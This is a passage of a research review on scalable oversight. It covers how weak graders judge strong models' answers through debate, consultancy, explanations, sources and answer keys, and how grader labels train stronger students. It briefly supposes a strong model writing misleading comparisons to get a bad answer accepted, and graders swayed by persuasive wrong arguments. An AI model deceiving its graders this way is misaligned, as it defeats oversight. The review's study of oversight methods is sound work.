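The 51.7% suggests that background can hurt, because the weak model did better without any. But the wording of the request seems to matter a lot. After a reviewer asked for simpler comparisons, Li and colleagues had the strong model write ordinary step-by-step explanations, and the plainest version gave 57.2% correct labels. They compared this with SEAM's 66.3%, but the explanations were apparently tested on all the pairs, so the fairer comparison is with SEAM's 60.7% on all the pairs. By that measure, the tree is ahead by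 3.5 points. On three of the datasets, with Llama 3 8B as the strong model, SEAM reached 55.5% and the strong model alone reached 55.0%.

We can learn little about specialised subjects from these results. In one published example, a user asks how to find drug dealers on Facebook, and one reply refuses while the other gives advice. In its comparison, the strong model writes explicitly that the refusal is correct, and a grader needs little background to see why. The same reviewer also pointed out that SEAM relies on the strong model honestly trying to follow its instructions. A model trying to get a bad answer accepted could write a misleading comparison.

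### One adviser or two opponents

*Consultancy* and *debate* are arrangements designed for a model that may mislead. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared them on a large scale in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024).

In consultancy, a single strong model argues for one answer. The grader asks it questions for a few rounds and then decides. The experimenters assign the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, so a grader that always believes the consultant scores 50%. (Li and colleagues let their consultant choose its side, which makes their figure hard to compare with others.)

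In debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers. In each round, both read the earlier rounds and then write their arguments at the same time. After the last round, the grader reads the whole exchange and picks an answer. Debate is meant to help because an equally capable opponent can expose a false argument that the grader would have missed.

Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions from each of nine datasets, and every question had two possible answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the consultant and the debater. The graders were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. On three of the datasets, the debaters could read and quote from an article that the grader could not see, and a program checked whether each quotation appeared in the article.

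On those three datasets, debate made every grader except Gemma 7B more accurate than it was alone. But all four graders did best when they had the article, so even a weak grader got more from reading the source than from a debate about it between two stronger models. This fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that a grader did worse with a paraphrase of the source than with the source itself.

Debate helped much less on the other text questions, which covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. GPT-3.5 gained a little, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with a debate than without one. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to follow the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro was reading arguments by copies of itself, which had no additional knowledge.

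Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. But the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, whereas a real adviser would usually be right, so this was an easy comparison for debate to win. Kenton and colleagues therefore also tested *open consultancy*, in which the consultant argues for the answer it chooses itself. The consultant chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images. The graders were about as likely to accept its answer when it was wrong as when it was right.

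When an opponent argued against the strong model's choice, graders caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones. An opponent may therefore be worth adding if the main aim is to find a strong model's mistakes.

In the lease case, one debater would quote the twelve-month rule and the other would have a reason to look for an exception and quote the low-value exemption. But two copies of one model have the same knowledge gaps. If neither knows about the exemption, the grader will never hear of it. More rounds won't help with that, and Kenton and colleagues found that three rounds were no better than one.

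### Debate with newer models

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and with people. They chose ten developments in science and technology that few people know much about, such as mirror life, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Each grader picked a statement before and after the debate.

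About half of the participants in each group held a false belief about the topic at the start. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). With a consultant, accuracy did not really change (51.3% to 48.8%).

The result is encouraging but fairly weak. An accuracy of 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, which are too small to show that people were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. However, confident answers were right more often. In a larger pool of people who had read a debate, 61% chose the right statement, but 75% of answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right, though only 28% of answers were that confident. A developer could keep the confident labels and send the rest to an expert.

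The model graders showed no consistent benefit. Here p is the probability of a change at least this large if debate made no difference.

| Grader | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
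| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

GPT-5.2 gained more than five points, so the paper's title is a little too sweeping. Claude Sonnet 4 lost more than six, which could be due to chance, although consultancy lowered its accuracy by nearly eight (p = .041). The clearest effect was on the small Gemma 3 4B, which fell from a reasonable score to roughly the level of random guessing. Kenton and colleagues' smallest grader was also a Gemma model, and debate made it worse too. If a very weak grader can't tell a good argument from a bad one, a persuasive case for the wrong answer can lead it to reject an answer it would otherwise have got right.

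Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps mainly when it gives the grader information it lacks. Most of the facts were probably in the models' training data, and a grader that already gets 85% right has little to gain from a debate, which could turn many of its correct answers into wrong ones. The human participants knew much less. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, debate helped most when the debaters could quote an article the grader had never seen. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, which found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the grader at telling right answers from wrong ones.

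In another part of the experiment, the researchers wrote a false belief about the topic into the grader's instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, but only from 4% to 20%. These figures may exaggerate how hard the models are to correct, because the instructions also told them to answer from the assigned point of view. The researchers wrote all the statements themselves and did not have experts check them, so a few of the answers marked correct may be wrong.

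### When the adviser is usually right

People who know that strong models are usually right tend to defer to them. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied how this deference affects human graders. They used questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, so that few participants would know the answers. The model was right on 75% of the questions.

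In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions after chatting with a model. Half of them first read model-written arguments for both possible answers. This group's final answers were 73% accurate and the other group's were 69%, a difference that was not statistically significant in the planned analysis. In a further analysis, the arguments clearly helped only on questions the model had got wrong.

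The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, with a warning that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also got a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4. The list didn't help. People were 73% accurate with it and 74% accurate without it. Experts who reviewed the lists thought only about 40% of the points were likely to be useful to a non-expert.

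The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Wrong answers usually contain many true statements. In the metformin case, someone who had confirmed the true claims might trust the dangerous conclusion more.

A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and they were also 73% accurate. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to give a reliable average, but the top two scores suggest that a good researcher may do better without seeing the model's answer first.

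None of these groups beat the 75% that they would have scored by agreeing with the model every time. This is harder to beat than it looks. Let q be the share of questions that the adviser gets right, a the grader's accuracy on those questions, and b its accuracy on the rest. Then

accuracy = q · a + (1 − q) · b

and always agreeing gives an accuracy of q. A grader does better than that only if

(1 − q) · b > q · (1 − a)

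which means that it has to reject more wrong advice than right advice. Suppose it rejects 10% of the right advice. If the adviser is right 75% of the time, the grader loses 7.5 points and has to catch 30% of the wrong advice to make up for it. If the adviser is right 95% of the time, the grader loses 9.5 points, and catching every single mistake would gain only 5.

So as models improve, a careful grader will often have lower accuracy than one that agrees with everything. But the purpose of a grader is to find mistakes, and one that agrees with everything finds none. The share of wrong advice a grader rejects, b, and the share of right advice it rejects, 1 − a, are more useful than accuracy.

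Recchia and colleagues applied similar reasoning to an older experiment with a more encouraging result, in which people working with a model did better than either the model alone or people alone. They suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This works as long as people know things the model does not, which will become less common.

### Passages or explanations?

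A strong model can explain the answer to a grader, or the grader can read the sources for itself. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared these two approaches with 80 people as the graders. Each person judged 20 claims that other people wrote to be hard to check. Some participants saw only the claim. Others also saw either ten paragraphs from Wikipedia or a short explanation that ChatGPT wrote after reading the same ten paragraphs. The explanation included a verdict, which was right for 78% of the claims.

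| What people saw besides the claim | Accuracy on all claims | Where ChatGPT was right | Where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

Overall, the two kinds of help were equally good, but the explanation took about one minute per claim to read, while the other took two and a half. When ChatGPT was wrong, though, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed anything unusual.

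We can also treat ChatGPT's verdict as the answer and people as its graders. Their balanced accuracy was about 0.55 with no help, 0.61 with the explanation and 0.67 with the paragraphs. By this measure the paragraphs were more useful than the explanation, even though overall accuracy was the same with both. Each group had only 16 people, and their scores varied a lot on the claims ChatGPT got wrong, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

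Si and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, ChatGPT explained both why the claim was true and why it was false. In the other, people saw the explanation together with the paragraphs. Both remedies made people less likely to follow ChatGPT when it was wrong, but neither made people more accurate overall than the paragraphs alone did.

Readers could reject some of the bad explanations without knowing the subject. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. ChatGPT argued that this was false because Neptune has 14 moons, and it also counted proposals for future missions as visits. But when an explanation leaves out an exception, a reader who doesn't know the subject can't tell that anything is missing.

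A later study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), supports the main finding with newer models. Explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong. They also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. Both studies tested people, and weak models may respond differently to explanations. But Kenton and colleagues found that their graders accepted a wrong consultant's answer about as readily as a right one's, which suggests that models have the same problem.

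### Using the strong model to find the source

The best argument for explanations is that they can contain knowledge the grader would never have searched for. A strong model that knows about the low-value exemption can name it in one sentence. An explanation can also connect two passages, as the windowless-floor question requires, or apply a general rule to a particular case. Search-assisted graders often failed at that step. Si and colleagues found that people who read a correct explanation did better than people who read the paragraphs.

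The argument for sources is that the grader doesn't have to trust whoever supplied them. If a strong model states that telephones count as low-value assets, a grader that doesn't know the subject can't check the claim. If the model quotes the standard, a simple program can check that the sentence is there. This helps only if the quotation is checked. Some of Si and colleagues' participants said they had trusted ChatGPT because it quoted the paragraphs, including when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong.

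A genuine quotation can also mislead, as the twelve-month rule would in the lease case. An opponent who looks for the missing exception can help prevent this, if the opponent knows more than the first model. Showing the grader the text around the quoted sentence can also help.

This suggests asking the strong model where to look, then giving the grader that passage without the strong model's opinion of the answer. If the suggestion was poor, the grader would usually get an irrelevant passage, which did little harm in Kumar and colleagues' tests as long as the right source was also there. There is still little evidence for this approach. Recchia and colleagues' participants were not helped by a similar aid, GPT-4's lists of points to look up, but they had already seen GPT-4's answer, and many of the points were poor. A fairer test would use a weak model as the grader and not show it the strong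 model's answer.

The approach also needs a source, and none exists for the solar-cell medians or for which of two competent legal drafts is better. For these questions, an explanation from a stronger model may be the only background available. The grader can check it for contradictions or compare it with an explanation from an unrelated model, but neither check will catch a mistake that both models make.

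## What happens when the background is wrong?

To find out how a mistake in the answer key affects grading, Krumdick and colleagues also deliberately gave their graders wrong keys. People edited the human-written answers, keeping the style but adding a false fact or faulty step that changed the final result. For comparison, the researchers tried keys taken at random from other questions, and GPT-4o answers that experts had marked as correct. They compared all of these on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. These are the kappas for the five graders together.

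| Key in the prompt | All questions | Questions the grader had answered correctly | Questions it had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, written by a person | 0.69 ± 0.06 | 0.74 ± 0.06 | 0.57 ± 0.08 |
| Correct, written by GPT-4o | 0.61 ± 0.07 | 0.66 ± 0.07 | 0.52 ± 0.09 |
| From another question | 0.50 ± 0.08 | 0.47 ± 0.08 | 0.09 ± 0.10 |
| None | 0.46 ± 0.08 | 0.56 ± 0.08 | 0.22 ± 0.09 |
| Subtly wrong | 0.21 ± 0.06 | 0.22 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.09 |

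The paper labels the last two columns only "Correct" and "Incorrect", but the columns match the split in the researchers' pairwise results. The labels can't refer to the answers under review, because kappa would be zero on a set where every answer is right.

An answer key from another question did no harm overall, much like the irrelevant documents in Kumar and colleagues' tests, but a subtly wrong key cut agreement from 0.46 to 0.21. A grader can easily see that a paragraph about bond yields is irrelevant to a question about a lease, but a worked solution that reaches the wrong figure looks just like a correct key.

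A wrong key misleads a grader just as the grader's own wrong answer did in Lin and colleagues' experiments. If the key to the lease question gives $10,500, the grader will fail the correct answer, $7,875, and every wrong answer except $10,500. A wrong key therefore causes many false rejects and few false accepts, the pattern Krumdick and colleagues found when graders marked one answer at a time.

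If 80 of 100 answers are right, and 2 of the 20 wrong ones repeat the key's mistake, a grader that always follows the wrong keys will give only 18 correct verdicts, for a kappa of about −0.04. The graders in the experiment reached 0.21, so they didn't always follow the wrong keys. When they departed from a key, it was mostly because of a reasoning error, such as stating that an answer agreed with the key when it did not. Sometimes, though, a grader noticed that the key was wrong. When one key swapped the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account, GPT-4o pointed out the mistake and passed the correct answer.

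Published keys contain such mistakes too. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 MT-Bench keys and found 15 (37.5%) faulty. GPT-4 wrote these keys, and the benchmark's standard procedure puts them in the grader's prompt. Some of the 15 have a correct final answer but invalid reasoning. These probably do less damage because the grader can still compare a response with the correct final answer.

### How often does the key have to be right?

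Let p be the probability that a key is right. Let h be the grader's score with a right key, w its score with a wrong key and a its score with no key. With keys of mixed quality, the grader's average score is

p · h + (1 − p) · w

and the keys help if this is greater than a, which means

p > (a − w) / (h − w)

With the kappas for all questions, the break-even point is (0.46 − 0.21) / (0.69 − 0.21), or about 0.52. A key that is right slightly more than half the time is better than no key, because a right key raises kappa by about as much (0.23) as a wrong one lowers it (0.25).

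For keys written by a model, 0.61 is a reasonable value for h, and it moves the break-even point to 0.625. Coincidentally, 62.5% of the MT-Bench keys were sound. If the faults in the rest were as damaging as the deliberate ones, the MT-Bench keys would have added nothing to kappa on average, while correct keys would have raised it by 0.15.

A wrong key does less harm to a grader that knows little. On questions the grader had answered correctly, the break-even point is (0.56 − 0.22) / (0.74 − 0.22), or 0.65. On the other questions it is slightly below zero, because kappa was no lower with a wrong key (0.24) than with none (0.22). By this measure, a grader that can't answer a question should use any available key.

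These figures are rough because the margins of error are wide. If all three kappas were off in the least favourable direction, the break-even point would be 0.81 for all questions and 0.47 for the questions the grader couldn't answer. In the most favourable direction, the figure for all questions would be 0.23. Kappas also don't average as the formula assumes, since the agreement expected by chance changes with the mix of verdicts. In the table, for example, kappa with a key from another question is 0.50 on all questions, which is higher than on either part of them (0.47 and 0.09). Accuracy does average, so a developer using the formula should measure h, w and a as accuracies.

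A second estimate avoids the averaging problem. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) study models that answer questions from a supplied set of facts. They prove that the average score of any fixed rule, such as "follow the context", changes linearly with the share of contexts that are right, as long as only that share changes and the right and wrong contexts each stay the same in kind.

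They then asked the same questions with right and wrong contexts. The score was the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With one Qwen3.5 model, the methods that relied on the context scored 64 to 72 when it was right and −57 to −74 when it was wrong. The model scored about −1 with no context. The break-even point from these scores is between 0.43 and 0.53, close to the estimate from the finance and mathematics questions.

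A wrong key does harm even above the break-even point. It affects every answer to its question, so a model that answers correctly loses the mark each time. When two models are compared, the better one will usually lose more marks.

### Graders that reject the key

The break-even calculation assumes that a wrong key misleads the grader. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found that graders often do not follow a false key. They tested thirteen graders on short factual questions from four datasets. Each question had a true key and a false one, and two answers of about a sentence, one matching each key. The grader was supposed to pass the answer that matched the key in its prompt and fail the other.

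The researchers made false keys in two main ways. A *random* false key was another answer of the same type from the same dataset, so a question about a goalkeeper might get the name of someone who never played football. GPT-5 wrote the *plausible* false keys, which might name a different goalkeeper. The table shows some graders' accuracy on science questions with random false keys.

| Grader | With the true key | With the false key |
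|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models followed the key better than the ordinary ones, though the 4B model gained little from reasoning on these questions. Size alone didn't help. On a set of real search queries, for example, Qwen3-30B lost 29 percentage points with random false keys and Qwen3-4B lost 24.

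Changing the prompt only partly helped. With random false keys on science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 49 points with the standard prompt and by 34 when the prompt included an explicit instruction to judge only by the key. Adding examples of the task to the prompt didn't help. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step reduced the problem with plausible keys but made it worse with random keys on science questions, where accuracy fell by 66 points.

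Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which step-by-step reasoning had led the grader to switch from following the answer key to going against it. In all 50, the grader had used its own knowledge to overrule the key. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the false answer in the key was "Bing Russell". The grader wrote that the key was wrong and that the answer should be Shere Khan, so it marked "Bing Russell" as incorrect.

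Lee and colleagues count it as an error when a grader ignores a false key and judges the answer correctly, though most people would call that good grading. They measure how often the grader follows the key, not how often its verdict is true, and when the key is false these measures are opposites. GPT-5 followed false keys 95.3% of the time, so its verdicts were correct only 4.7% of the time, while GPT-4o's were correct about half the time. The grader that follows the key most often is the best one only if the keys are reliable, because it also makes the most errors when they are false.

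Lee and colleagues have a good reason to want graders to follow the answer key. Facts change and some answers vary by region, so a key may be right where the grader's knowledge is out of date. For example, a grader that learned an old cut-off for metformin should follow a key that gives the new one. But the grader can't distinguish this case from one in which the key is wrong and what it learned is correct.

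A grader can also overrule a key that is too narrow rather than wrong. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), researchers checked 30 verdicts that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave with a key and found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the key was apparently the name of the actress who played the girl in the 2003 film. The answer said that the boy and girl have no names, and Gemini ignored the key and passed it. The researchers accepted the answer as correct under a more obvious reading of the question, although the book calls the girl Sally.

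### When does a false key win?

Krumdick and colleagues' graders seem to have followed wrong answer keys, while Lee and colleagues' graders seem to have ignored them. Separating the two answers that Lee and colleagues' graders had to mark removes part of this disagreement. Here are the results on science questions when the key was wrong.

| Grader | Kind of false key | Failed the true answer | Passed the answer that matched the key |
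|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Random | 85.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o | Plausible | 93.7% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Random | 42.1% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Plausible | 63.5% | 94.1% |
| GPT-5 | Random | 91.8% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5 | Plausible | 96.4% | 99.8% |

A grader that always followed the key would have 100% in both columns, and one that went only by the truth would have 0%. With random false keys, GPT-4o in effect required an answer to agree with both the key and its own knowledge, so it failed the true answer as well as the false one that matched the key.

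So GPT-4o rejected true answers in both experiments when the key was false. Krumdick and colleagues count those verdicts as errors, while Lee and colleagues count them as successes. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o disobeyed the key almost only when an answer repeated the key's falsehood. Such answers were probably rare in Krumdick and colleagues' data, since few models will make the same mistake as an edited key. This kind of disobedience helps keep the grader from accepting false answers, but it doesn't stop the grader from rejecting correct ones.

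The rest of the difference probably comes from the questions and the answer keys. In the simplest kind of *knowledge conflict*, a prompt contradicts a fact that almost any model has learned. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of a prompt stating that the capital of France is London. Research on such conflicts suggests that several conditions affect whether a model follows the prompt or what it has learned.

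One factor is how well the grader knows the subject. When Lee and colleagues chose a false key that matched what the grader already believed, accuracy hardly fell. The graders also followed false keys more readily on facts that change quickly than on permanent ones, and they were more likely to reject a false key if it named a famous person rather than an obscure one. Lee and colleagues' science questions cover well-known facts, but many of the finance questions in BFF-Bench were too hard for the graders to answer.

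How far the background is from the truth also matters. *When to Trust Context* (2025) uses a question about the year a census took place in an Iranian village. The correct answer is 2006, and a false passage might say 1966 or 2106. A model that has never heard of the village can still reject 2106, because that year hasn't happened yet, but it has no reason to doubt 1966. The wrong keys in Krumdick and colleagues' experiment were more like the 1966 error than the 2106 one. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o passed the answer that matched the false key 14% of the time when the key was random and 61% of the time when it was plausible.

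Models also rely more on a false statement when the text around it supports it. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes passages where only a name has been changed from passages written to argue coherently for the false answer, and cites earlier evidence that models rely more on coherent text. The edited keys in Krumdick and colleagues' experiment were full solutions with reasoning, while Lee and colleagues' keys were usually a word or a name. Background written by a strong model will nearly always be coherent, so a grader may be especially likely to accept its mistakes.

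Finally, models differ in how readily they accept wrong background. *ClashEval* (2024) tested what models do when a document contradicts a correct answer they had given without it. GPT-4o switched to the document's wrong answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31% of the time. When the document was right and the model had been wrong, both switched about 90% of the time. Claude Opus was therefore much better at telling good documents from bad ones. These are older models, and they were answering questions rather than grading.

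Most of these conditions make a weak grader in a specialised subject more likely to accept a false key, because the grader knows little about the question and the background is likely to be plausible and coherent. The grader will overrule a key mainly on common, stable facts, which it could have graded with little help.

### Checking keys before using them

The most reliable safeguard is to have a person who knows the subject check the keys, which Krumdick and colleagues recommend as the minimum. Checking keys is usually less work than writing them. In the first table, keys written by GPT-4o and then checked gave a kappa of 0.61, against 0.69 for human-written keys, and the margins of error overlap. A model tends to favour its own answers even more when one of them is also the key, so a different model should write the keys if possible.

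An expert can approve a model's answer only where it is correct, and GPT-4o answered 68.1% of the finance questions correctly. A person would still have to write or correct the answer key for the other 51, which are probably among the questions where a weak grader most needs help.

A developer who can't check every key can estimate p by checking a random sample. If 15 of 40 sampled keys are faulty, the share of good keys in the whole collection is probably between about 47% and 78%. That range includes the break-even point, so the sample is too small to show whether the keys help. If only 2 of the 40 are faulty, the keys are very likely worth using, though the ones behind important results are still worth checking.

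Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, recommend testing graders on answers of known quality. They had graders rate the same answers from 1 to 5, with and without the claims of six other speakers in the prompt. On one set of questions, Mistral 7B gave lower ratings when all six speakers made the same false claim and higher ratings when all six were right. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini did the reverse, and Qwen2.5-7B hardly reacted. Because the effect differs between graders, correcting for it requires testing the particular grader first.

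The same test can supply the numbers for the break-even formula. A developer takes a set of answers that experts have marked and has the grader mark them with good keys, with deliberately damaged keys and with no key. The damaged keys should contain likely mistakes, such as an outdated rule or a missing exception, since graders may recognize absurd ones as wrong.

### What a disagreement reveals

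Another safeguard is to have the grader give one verdict before it sees the background and another afterwards, as Guerra and colleagues suggest for graders that read a discussion between models. If the verdict changes, the developer knows that the background decided it and can send the case to a person. A grader that reads the background first is less useful for this, because models tend to repeat what they have just read. Pham Van and Tran gave their Qwen3.5 model wrong context for questions it could answer correctly on its own. Even when allowed to use its own knowledge, it got only 8.2% of them right.

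But a disagreement between the model and the context doesn't show which one is wrong. Pham Van and Tran tested this on AdaCAD, a method that gives the context more weight the more it shifts the model's predictions. With wrong contexts, the average shift for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.375 on questions the model could answer alone and 0.367 on questions it couldn't, so the shift was useless for deciding which source to trust. On the questions it could answer alone, the model gave a wrong answer 70% of the time with AdaCAD and 20% of the time with an ordinary prompt.

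How useful it is to flag disagreements depends on how much the grader knows. Let p again be the share of keys that are right, and k the share of questions the grader can answer. If their mistakes are independent and two wrong answers never match, the grader and the key agree only when both are right. The grader will then dispute a share 1 − pk of the keys, and the share of disputed keys that are really wrong is

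(1 − p) / (1 − pk)

If 90% of the keys are right, this gives:

| Questions the grader can answer | Keys it disputes | Disputed keys that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 12% |
| 60% | 46% | 22% |
| 95% | 15% | 69% |

A strong grader is good at detecting wrong answer keys. A weak grader disputes most keys, right or wrong, so a person who reviewed the disputed keys would find few more mistakes than in a random sample. In practice they would find slightly fewer than this suggests, because some wrong keys will match the grader's own mistake and never come up for review.

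Pham Van and Tran built a more elaborate system on the same principle. The model first writes down, six times, what it knows about each fact in the context. A statement that appears all six times counts for more than one that appears once. A small trained classifier then weighs the possible answers, using the user's estimate of how often the context is right. When the context was wrong but the model could answer correctly without it, the system raised the share of right answers from 8% to 67% for the Qwen3.5 model and from 12% to 32% for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

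The system failed where the model lacked the relevant knowledge. On yes-or-no questions about housing law, the Qwen3.5 model was wrong about 60% of the time on its own. The system scored 2.0 on these questions, compared with 11.4 for simply reading the context. The experiments tested question answering, but a grader would face the same limit because it can't check its background against knowledge it lacks.

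### Independent sources

When the grader can't check a source, the developer may be able to check it against a second one. Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, make their mistakes independently, and give the same wrong answer 30% of the time when both are wrong. They will agree on about 65% of questions, and 98% of those shared answers will be right. The developer can use the shared answers and have a person look at the questions where the sources disagree.

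Nearly all of this gain comes from the sources being independent. If the second source copied the first, the two would always agree and still be right only 80% of the time. Two web pages may repeat the same press release, and two models may have learned from the same pages. In the lease case, a textbook and an accounting firm's summary are better evidence than two explanations from the same model. The standard itself is better still, because it settles the question.

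False pages are common even when nobody means to deceive. Pham Van and Tran recall that in 2024 a search engine's AI advised people to put glue in pizza sauce, based on a joke in a forum. People can also plant false pages, knowing that automatic systems will read them. Someone who can plant one page can often plant several, so counting the pages that agree is a poor defence. It is safer to limit the search to publishers that a person has approved in advance, but this misses answers found elsewhere.

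A grader given both sources in one prompt may not compare them. In Kumar and colleagues' test on news summaries, the grader relied on a short reference summary even though it also had the full article, which could have corrected the summary. An older study, *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), found that models used only a few of the passages they had retrieved, and relied on their own knowledge when the passages disagreed. The models' confidence didn't indicate whether there was a conflict. It is better to have the grader mark the answer once with each source and have a program compare the verdicts.

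### When to give no verdict

If the sources disagree and the grader can't tell which is right, it can abstain. Pham Van and Tran work out when a system should abstain if it gains one point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and scores nothing for abstaining. If q is the probability that the answer is right, answering scores q − (1 − q) on average, which is positive only when q is above one half.

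A wrong verdict often costs more than a right one gains. If it costs c points, the condition becomes

q > c / (1 + c)

so a grader should be at least 90% sure if a wrong verdict does nine times as much harm as a right one does good. Someone checking medical advice might reasonably ask for more than that.

The rule works only if the grader's estimate of q is accurate, and wrong background can distort that estimate. Pham Van and Tran's system estimated its confidence well on the kind of data it was trained on. With Llama 3.1 8B, it was much too confident on the *ClashEval* documents, most of which contained a false statement. It gave its answers an average 49% probability of being right, but only 18% were. Abstaining when unsure still gave better scores than always answering, but a developer should set the threshold on marked examples that include faulty background, and repeat the test when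 the subject or the source of the background changes.

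## Do better-informed labels train a better model?

A grader's verdicts often become training data, as in Burns and colleagues' experiment, where the strong model learned from the weak model's labels. Large gains in label accuracy have sometimes produced small gains in the trained model, or none, so background material that improves the labels may not improve the model much. The usual measure of success can also fall when the model improves.

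### How much of the gap does training close?

Researchers often call the strong model in this kind of training the *student*. Burns and colleagues measured its progress with the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak grader) / (ceiling − weak grader)

All three terms are accuracies on the same test. A PGR of 0 means the student is no more accurate than the grader that labeled its training data, and a PGR of 1 means it reached the ceiling, the accuracy of a copy trained on true labels.

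PGR can be misleading when the grader improves. These numbers are invented.

| | Weak grader | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No background | 60% | 75% | 90% | 0.50 |
| With background | 80% | 84% | 90% | 0.40 |

The background makes the student nine points more accurate, yet the PGR falls because the grader gains even more. One solution is to measure both students from the unaided grader's 60%, which gives the second student a PGR of 0.80. PGR also exaggerates small differences when the grader is close to the ceiling, so it is best to look at the student's accuracy as well.

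Burns and colleagues trained models from the GPT-4 family, whose largest model had used about ten million times as much computing as the smallest. Students nearly always beat their graders, but by very different margins. On 22 language tasks, the PGR was often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the smallest graders and could exceed 0.4 when the grader and student were similar in size. For predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, it was usually about 0.1.

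### Scattered and consistent mistakes

A student can beat its grader partly because wrong labels can cancel out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a grader marks 1,000 answers about leases, 100 of which depend on the exemption for low-value assets. If it marks a random tenth of all the answers wrongly, the student will see the exemption treated correctly about 90 times and incorrectly about 10 times. The simplest rule that fits most of these labels is that the exemption exists.

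Now suppose the grader has no information about the exemption. It marks those 100 answers wrongly and the other 900 correctly. Its labels are still 90% accurate, but they consistently train the student to answer as if there were no exemption. The student will probably end up at about 90%, unless it has already learned the rule well enough that the wrong labels don't change its answers. The student trained on the randomly wrong labels could get close to 100%.

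Background material can replace random mistakes with consistent ones. Suppose the careless grader reads a page about leases before every verdict, and the page corrects its random slips but leaves out a rule that decides 5% of the answers. The labels are then 95% accurate instead of 90%, but they may train a worse student, because the remaining mistakes follow a pattern that the student can learn. A separate key for each question is safer in this respect, since a mistake in one key affects only one question. But if one model wrote all the keys, it may have made the same mistake in many of them.

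Burns and colleagues found signs that students learn their graders' mistakes. Students agreed with their graders more often than the graders were right, so they must have copied some of the errors. When the student was much stronger than the grader, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping training at peak accuracy would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding the peak requires true labels. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. In early experiments with artificial errors, students did better when the errors were hard to imitate.

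One remedy is to let the student partly trust itself. Burns and colleagues changed the training target for each item to

(1 − α) × grader's label + α × student's own answer

where α is usually 0.5. If the grader gives an answer a 30% chance of being right and the student thinks it is right, the target becomes 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, so the student's view wins. With the smallest grader and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It helps when the student knows better than the grader. When the grader has just read the relevant rule and the student doesn't know it, the same formula protects the student's mistake.

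### What the student can learn from a weaker grader

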